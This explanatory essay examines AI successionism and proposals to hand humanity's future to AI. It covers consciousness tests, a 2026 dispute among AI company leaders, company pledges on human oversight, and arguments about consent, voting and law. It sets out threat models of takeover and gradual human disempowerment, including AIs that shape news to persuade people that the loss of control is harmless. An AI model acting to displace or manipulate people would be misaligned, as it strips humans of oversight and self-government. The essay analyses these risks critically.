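In 2025 and 2026, researchers could not settle whether any AI was conscious. One common method is to take a theory of human consciousness and check whether an AI has the features it describes. According to global workspace theory, for example, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, so researchers can look for a similar arrangement in an AI. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of fourteen such features from several theories. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AIs of the time, but also no obvious technical obstacle to building one.

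The method is reliable only if the theories of consciousness behind it are correct. In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of neuroscientists, published a test of global workspace theory and its rival, integrated information theory. They recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at pictures, and the results contradicted important predictions of both theories. The disagreement between the theories matters for successors because integrated information theory implies that an ordinary computer can't be conscious to any significant degree, whatever program it runs.

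Another approach is to check whether a model's reports about itself are accurate. In October 2025 Anthropic described experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and then asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Imitation of human writing would not easily explain this result. But accurate self-reports are not enough to show that a model feels anything, since a car's warning light also reports accurately on the engine and we don't think the car has feelings.

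In January 2026 Derek Shiller, who had argued for artificial replacement in 2017, and his colleagues published a model that combines evidence from many competing theories of consciousness. They found that the evidence weighed against consciousness in the chatbots of 2024, though not decisively. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case no silicon successor would be conscious.

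### What each proposal loses without consciousness

If AIs can't be conscious, none will ever meet Faggella's conditions, and his proposal becomes an argument against handing over at all. The danger is that humans could wrongly judge an AI to be conscious. Suppose an AI passed every test without ever having felt anything, and humans contentedly died out and left the future to it. Nobody would be left to discover the mistake, and everything that future people would have experienced would be lost.

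The same mistake would do much less harm under Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal, because their heirs take over only when humans are already gone. In the table of options, unconscious heirs would have no value, so the expected value of building them would fall to 90 if they were safe to build and 88 if they were dangerous. Prevention, at 91, would have been the better choice in both cases.

Unconscious heirs might also be useful for bringing people back, even if their own lives had no value. A machine could look after stored human embryos until the Earth was habitable again, or work to make it habitable, without feeling anything. Bringing people back this way would require artificial wombs and some way of raising children without human adults, so it may never be practical.

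## The 2026 dispute over who may hand humanity's future to AI

Any conditional handover needs someone to decide whether an AI meets the conditions. In November 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether anyone should make that decision.

The argument had started a few weeks earlier with a Harvard lecture by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. He thought they accepted it because it seemed inevitable, not because they agreed it was good, and he urged his audience to reject it. When he published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he noted that the views were his own and not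 necessarily OpenAI's.

On 11 November Teslo made a similar claim in *Handing over humanity*, the essay about the AI lab employee who expected to live under a machine's permanent rule. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that many people there considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes, a view called "handoverism". The investor Bill Gurley brought the word to a much larger audience on 16 November, days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

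Teslo's main example was the blogger Scott Alexander, who had written that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would prefer to let it arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo doubted that anyone could ever establish that an AI was so benevolent, and asked when most of humanity would get to agree.

### What Axios reported and what Amodei denied

On 25 November Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told Mills that some employees there agreed that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases it should.

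Mills also listed public statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 Amodei told the *New York Times* that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AIs distributed resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans. But Mills noted that Amodei had also expected many cases in which people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which is close to rejecting handover.

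Rival executives had already publicly supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and later that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

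Amodei replied within hours. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and thought that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing government to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

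Both the report and the denial could be true, because Amodei was describing his own position, which may differ from his employees' views. Axios's statement adds no evidence, since its sources are still anonymous. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that it matched everything Amodei had said in public, and that the nearest thing to an exception was a slide from a 2023 company presentation. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replied that one could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Jan Leike, who works on alignment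 at Anthropic, has also disavowed handover.

Everyone involved had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic's shares had been on sale for about a week, and most Americans dislike the idea of an AI government. Amodei in turn accused other chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He said they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products.

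### Where a task ends and government begins

Amodei's defence depends on distinguishing AI that governs people from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks the second kind is often desirable because it will save lives. The distinction is clear for the car, since the passenger chooses where to go and can change her mind on the way.

The line between delegating tasks and handing over government is less clear for a health minister whose AI sends her 200 recommendations a day. In a ten-hour day she has three minutes for each, and she will probably approve nearly all of them. No one has handed over the government, and every recommendation is a task, but the AI is making most of the decisions. By the standard of Chin and colleagues, she is still in control if she can change the AI's goals and get different recommendations the next day. She has lost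 control if nobody in her department understands the health service well enough to know what to change.

The phrase "free will" adds to the confusion because the dispute is about control succession, the handover of control to AI, and people under an AI government could still make their own private choices.

The dispute is about who may hand humanity's future to AI, not about whether humans should go extinct. The employee in Teslo's essay accepted AI rule largely because he feared that everyone would die, and someone with that fear may care more about human survival than most people do. Teslo separately discusses people who welcome human extinction and describes their view as uncommon.

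### How many developers are successionists?

The best evidence of what any one person believes is a signed statement. Richard Sutton has said on the record that he would accept the end of humanity under some conditions, whereas we know Larry Page's view mainly from Musk and other guests at a party. But a few names are weak evidence of how common the view is. Journalists look for striking quotations, which would make successionists seem more numerous than they are. On the other hand, developers know how the public feels about being replaced, so some who hold the view probably keep quiet.

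Attendance at Faggella's symposia is even weaker evidence. Andrew Critch estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction. This at least concerns the relevant attitude, but it is one person's estimate, and the people a researcher happens to talk to are not a random sample.

Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the companies. This is another personal impression, and the two figures together don't show that a quarter or a third of handover supporters would accept extinction, because Critch was estimating the views of a different group.

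Surveys of AI researchers have more often asked what they expect than what they want. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A researcher who answered 50 per cent might have feared that outcome or welcomed it. The survey also gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so a successionist would have had trouble answering some of the questions.

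I suspect that developers who would welcome human extinction are a small minority and that those who expect or accept AI rule are a much larger group. An exact percentage would matter less than the views of the people who decide what to build. In a company of 4,000 people, 10 per cent might be successionists, but perhaps a dozen executives decide what it builds, and either none or six of them might be successionists.

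### What the companies have promised

In principle, a company's policy binds its staff whatever they privately believe. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic also wrote that giving AIs power people could not take back would call for extreme caution, and that it wanted to avoid such decisions for now. The commitment is real, but "current period" and "for now" leave later decisions open.

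OpenAI went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They proposed that all leading companies agree to limits on how far AI may surpass people, and that a company should have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each one.

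The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower scores mean better prediction. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

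Perplexity also measures how capable a model is, not how much authority people give it. A government could put a fairly weak model in charge of its courts, and a very strong model could be used only for protein chemistry. A limit on ability would make a violent takeover less likely, but people could still hand decisions to models below the limit.

Mowshowitz thinks that the companies have no real alternative to handover, and that most of their leaders know the public does not want it, so they talk about democracy and control and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the details. He knows of only one plan better than handover, which is not to build superintelligence. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has suggested another plan, in which people use monitoring and well-behaved AIs to keep dangerous AIs too weak to threaten the world. But this would require limiting the rate of progress, and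 Barak does not know a good way to do that.

### Why the view might spread among people who build AI

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit offers an explanation for successionism that does not depend on whether it is true. Most people who build advanced AI have heard the argument that it could kill everyone, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good people. Psychologists call the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs cognitive dissonance, and Kulveit thinks ideas that relieve it tend to spread.

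He describes four other sources of strain. Developers may be sad that AI will outdo humans at things they are proud of. A future without any value is dreadful to think about. People want to be on the winning side of history. And they have learned from two centuries of experience that technology makes life better, which is hard to square with a technology that might end it. Successionism relieves all these strains at once. If AI is our worthy heir, then the developer is a hero, the losing side was bound to lose, and the future will be good even though we won't be in it.

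Kulveit does not think anyone designed successionism for this purpose. People combine ideas they already have, such as Moravec's mind children or the campaign against speciesism, and others repeat the combinations that make them feel better. A developer can also relieve the strain by deciding that the risk is small, or that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI first. Kulveit thinks these beliefs are more common than successionism.

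Kulveit's account predicts that the strain will be worst among the people closest to building advanced AI. Teslo's impression that support for handover is higher inside the companies fits this, if we can extend the account from succession to handover. But it also fits the simpler explanation that people who like the idea of powerful AI apply for jobs building it. One could distinguish these explanations by asking new employees for their views when they join and again three years later. If Kulveit is right, their views should shift after they start work.

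Some readers of his post doubted that the strain exists. One suggested that most successionists have never felt the fear or sadness because they assume progress is good. Another, who was sympathetic to succession and did not work in AI, said none of the temptations applied to them.

Even if Kulveit is entirely right about why people believe in successionism, it could still be true. A man might believe his house is safe from flooding because he can't bear the thought of moving, but the house may in fact be on a hill. We would have to check a map to find out. Kulveit sets the question of truth aside for most of the post, though he says he considers successionist ideologies false and dangerous.

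One could also explain the beliefs of Kulveit's own side this way. Another reader mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI catastrophe because it makes them feel they know a momentous secret. If that discredited the fear of AI, Kulveit's account would discredit successionism, and neither side would need to read the other's arguments.

The origin of a belief matters when we have only someone's word for it. If a developer would have come to think humanity replaceable whether or not it was, his belief is no evidence that it is. So Kulveit's account is a reason not to defer to developers on this subject. It does not weaken Shiller's argument for artificial replacement, because we can check Shiller's premises ourselves.

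### Taking a risk on everyone's behalf

In early 2026 Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that many of the people building superintelligence put the risk to humanity at 10 to 20 per cent (openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). A 10 per cent chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 830 million deaths on average. A developer may sincerely believe that superintelligence is worth this danger, but Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that the companies are imposing such dangers without anyone's consent.

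The developer might answer that the gamble is in everyone's interest. In an invented example, AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone immediately and otherwise gives each person forty more years of life. The expected remaining life of a 70-year-old woman would increase from 15 years to 49.5 (0.9 × 55), and that of a 10-year-old boy from 75 years to 103.5 (0.9 × 115).

But a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably add decades to her life. The calculation also treats the risk as if each person faced it separately, in which case about 7.5 billion people would survive and humanity would continue. In fact, everyone would survive or die together. The boy's own chance of survival is the same either way, but a grandmother who wants her family to continue has much more to lose when everyone shares the same fate. Waiting also changes the figures,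 because the boy could gain the forty years later, when the technology was safer, while the woman of 70 might not live to see it. Their interests conflict, and a company that chooses between them is making a political decision.

Developers more often say that someone worse will build superintelligence if they don't. Scott Alexander defends a version of this argument, in which the more careful companies race ahead and use their lead to make the technology safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes that Alexander's plan is more thoughtful in tone than an openly nationalistic plan to win the race, but almost the same in practice.

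One problem is that every company can argue that its own AI would be safer than its rivals'. Suppose three companies each believe that their own AI would have a 5 per cent risk of causing disaster and that either rival's would have a 20 per cent risk. Each then has a reason to race, but at most one can be right, and racing leaves all three less time for safety.

A careful company might still reduce the danger by winning the AI race if a truly reckless one would otherwise win. The law sometimes excuses people on such grounds, as when a hiker breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard, but not if the hiker could have phoned for help. Aguirre told the committee that the heads of two AI companies had recently said they would like to slow down but could not do so alone. By that reasoning, they should ask governments to slow everyone down. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits is a step in that direction.

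### Whether a vote would be enough

Aguirre's institute wants a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A fair worldwide vote could then favour a permanent handover by 60 per cent to 40. In ordinary elections the losers accept defeat partly because they keep their basic rights and can win next time, but the losers of this vote would have no later chance to win.

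Requiring unanimity would be too strict, because one person could stop eight billion from getting something they badly wanted. A better arrangement might let the 60 per cent live under AI rule while the rest kept governing themselves. This could work if the handover covered only some countries and the AI could be trusted to leave the others alone, but not if the handover risked everyone's survival, because people who rejected it would face the same risk.

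A ban also imposes the majority's choice on a minority, including patients who might die waiting for a cure. Later voters can reverse a ban, unlike a handover to AI, but that may be too late for those patients.

People who have not been born can't vote in either case. Every generation makes decisions for later ones, but usually leaves them able to undo the damage. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. A handover to AI could also have an expiry date, but this would protect future people only if the AI gave up power on that date. That is the same commitment problem that could lead to war.

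Kulveit argues that people alive now have no right to make an extinction-level decision for everyone who might come later. He leaves open that a much wiser humanity might choose some form of handover after long reflection. One reader thought this conceded too much, and guessed that most people would not want their descendants to dwindle to nothing while AI prospered, even if humans had become as wise as they could be. The two positions are compatible, because a wiser humanity might well refuse.

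### Displacement without violated rights

Humanity might also give way to AI without ever deciding to. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has suggested that gradual displacement would be acceptable if it violated nobody's rights. AIs would earn money, buy property from willing sellers and slowly come to run most of the world, much as industrialists once took over from landed aristocrats. In this analogy, the industrialists stole nothing from the aristocrats, and many of the aristocrats' descendants did well.

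The table gives an invented example of how this could happen while humans grew richer. The part of the economy that humans run grows by 2 per cent a year, and the part that AIs run grows by 20 per cent.

| | Today | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the human-run economy | 100 | 149 | 221 |
| Output of the AI-run economy | 10 | 383 | 14,698 |
| Human-run share | 91% | 28% | 1.5% |

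After forty years, humans produce more than twice as much as they do today, and no one has broken a law. But humans may still be worse off in some ways. The supply of land, unlike that of cars, can't grow much, so humans would be bidding for it against buyers with more than sixty times their income.

Humans could avoid this by owning the AI companies and living on the profits. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by six researchers including Jan Kulveit and David Krueger, explains why that might not last. According to the summary in *human empowerment in an ai society*, the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they depend on people taking part. As that dependence ends, they may drift away from human interests, even if no rogue superintelligence conquers us.

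Governments need workers to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders, so even a dictator has some reason to keep his people educated and reasonably content. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes and machines did the policing, a general strike would no longer threaten the government. The government could then change the laws on who owns the AI companies, and human shareholders would have little power to stop it.

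Losses in one area would make losses in the others worse. People with less money have less political influence, and companies can use theirs to weaken the rules that protect human jobs. If AIs also write most of the news and entertainment, they may persuade people that none of this is a problem. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon has observed that organisations, whatever their original aims, tend to give more and more of themselves to AI because those that do so succeed.

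Barnett could fairly reply that he did not have this case in mind, because a state that took people's shares would have violated their rights. But then his condition is very demanding, because someone would have to keep enforcing human rights for centuries in a world where humans could no longer enforce anything themselves.

Sales between willing parties can also harm people who sell nothing. A mining company could buy a village's houses one at a time, at generous prices, until only one family is left, the school has closed and the bus no longer comes. That family would have lost its village even though every neighbour sold freely. If people have a right to govern themselves together, as Amodei's talk of self-determination implies, a series of voluntary sales could take that right away even if no single sale did.

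Not every gradual change would necessarily be wrong. If humans kept enough votes, land and income to reverse course, they might accept a future in which AIs did most of the work and owned much of the property. Barnett's condition would have to protect humans' ability to reverse course as well as each person's right to refuse a sale.

### Responses from politicians and the law

Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, raised both worries at the same Canadian committee hearing as Aguirre. He said that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Even if companies kept control of it, he expected AI to replace humans throughout society, with political power passing to systems that make decisions too quickly for people to take part. According to openparliament.ca, he also said that some people in the industry want humanity replaced and regard this as the next step in evolution,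 a view he called "an incredibly antisocial attitude".

Krueger proposed that the world stop making the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, since few factories can make them. Max Tegmark, who also gave evidence, wanted governments to treat AI companies like drug companies and make them prove that their products are safe before selling them. Some Canadian lawmakers have called for an international ban on superintelligence, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. In the United States, Maryland governor Wes Moore told Axios that God had given dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

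Yoshua Bengio has called for criminal law. Such a law would have to forbid an act, such as training a model above a certain size without permission. Punishing people for thinking that AI should replace humanity would be an attack on free speech, and it would not cover careless developers who fear extinction. Intent could still matter in sentencing, as it does when courts distinguish murder from manslaughter.

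Existing laws deal with parts of the problem. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. This would make it harder for AIs to own property in their own names, and so to buy humans out. A company run entirely by AI could still own property in either state, as long as humans held the shares on paper.

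In September 2025, Albania's prime minister appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public contracts, hoping it would be harder to bribe than a human. A rule that only humans may hold office would prevent such appointments, but it would not stop an elected minister from approving whatever an AI proposed.
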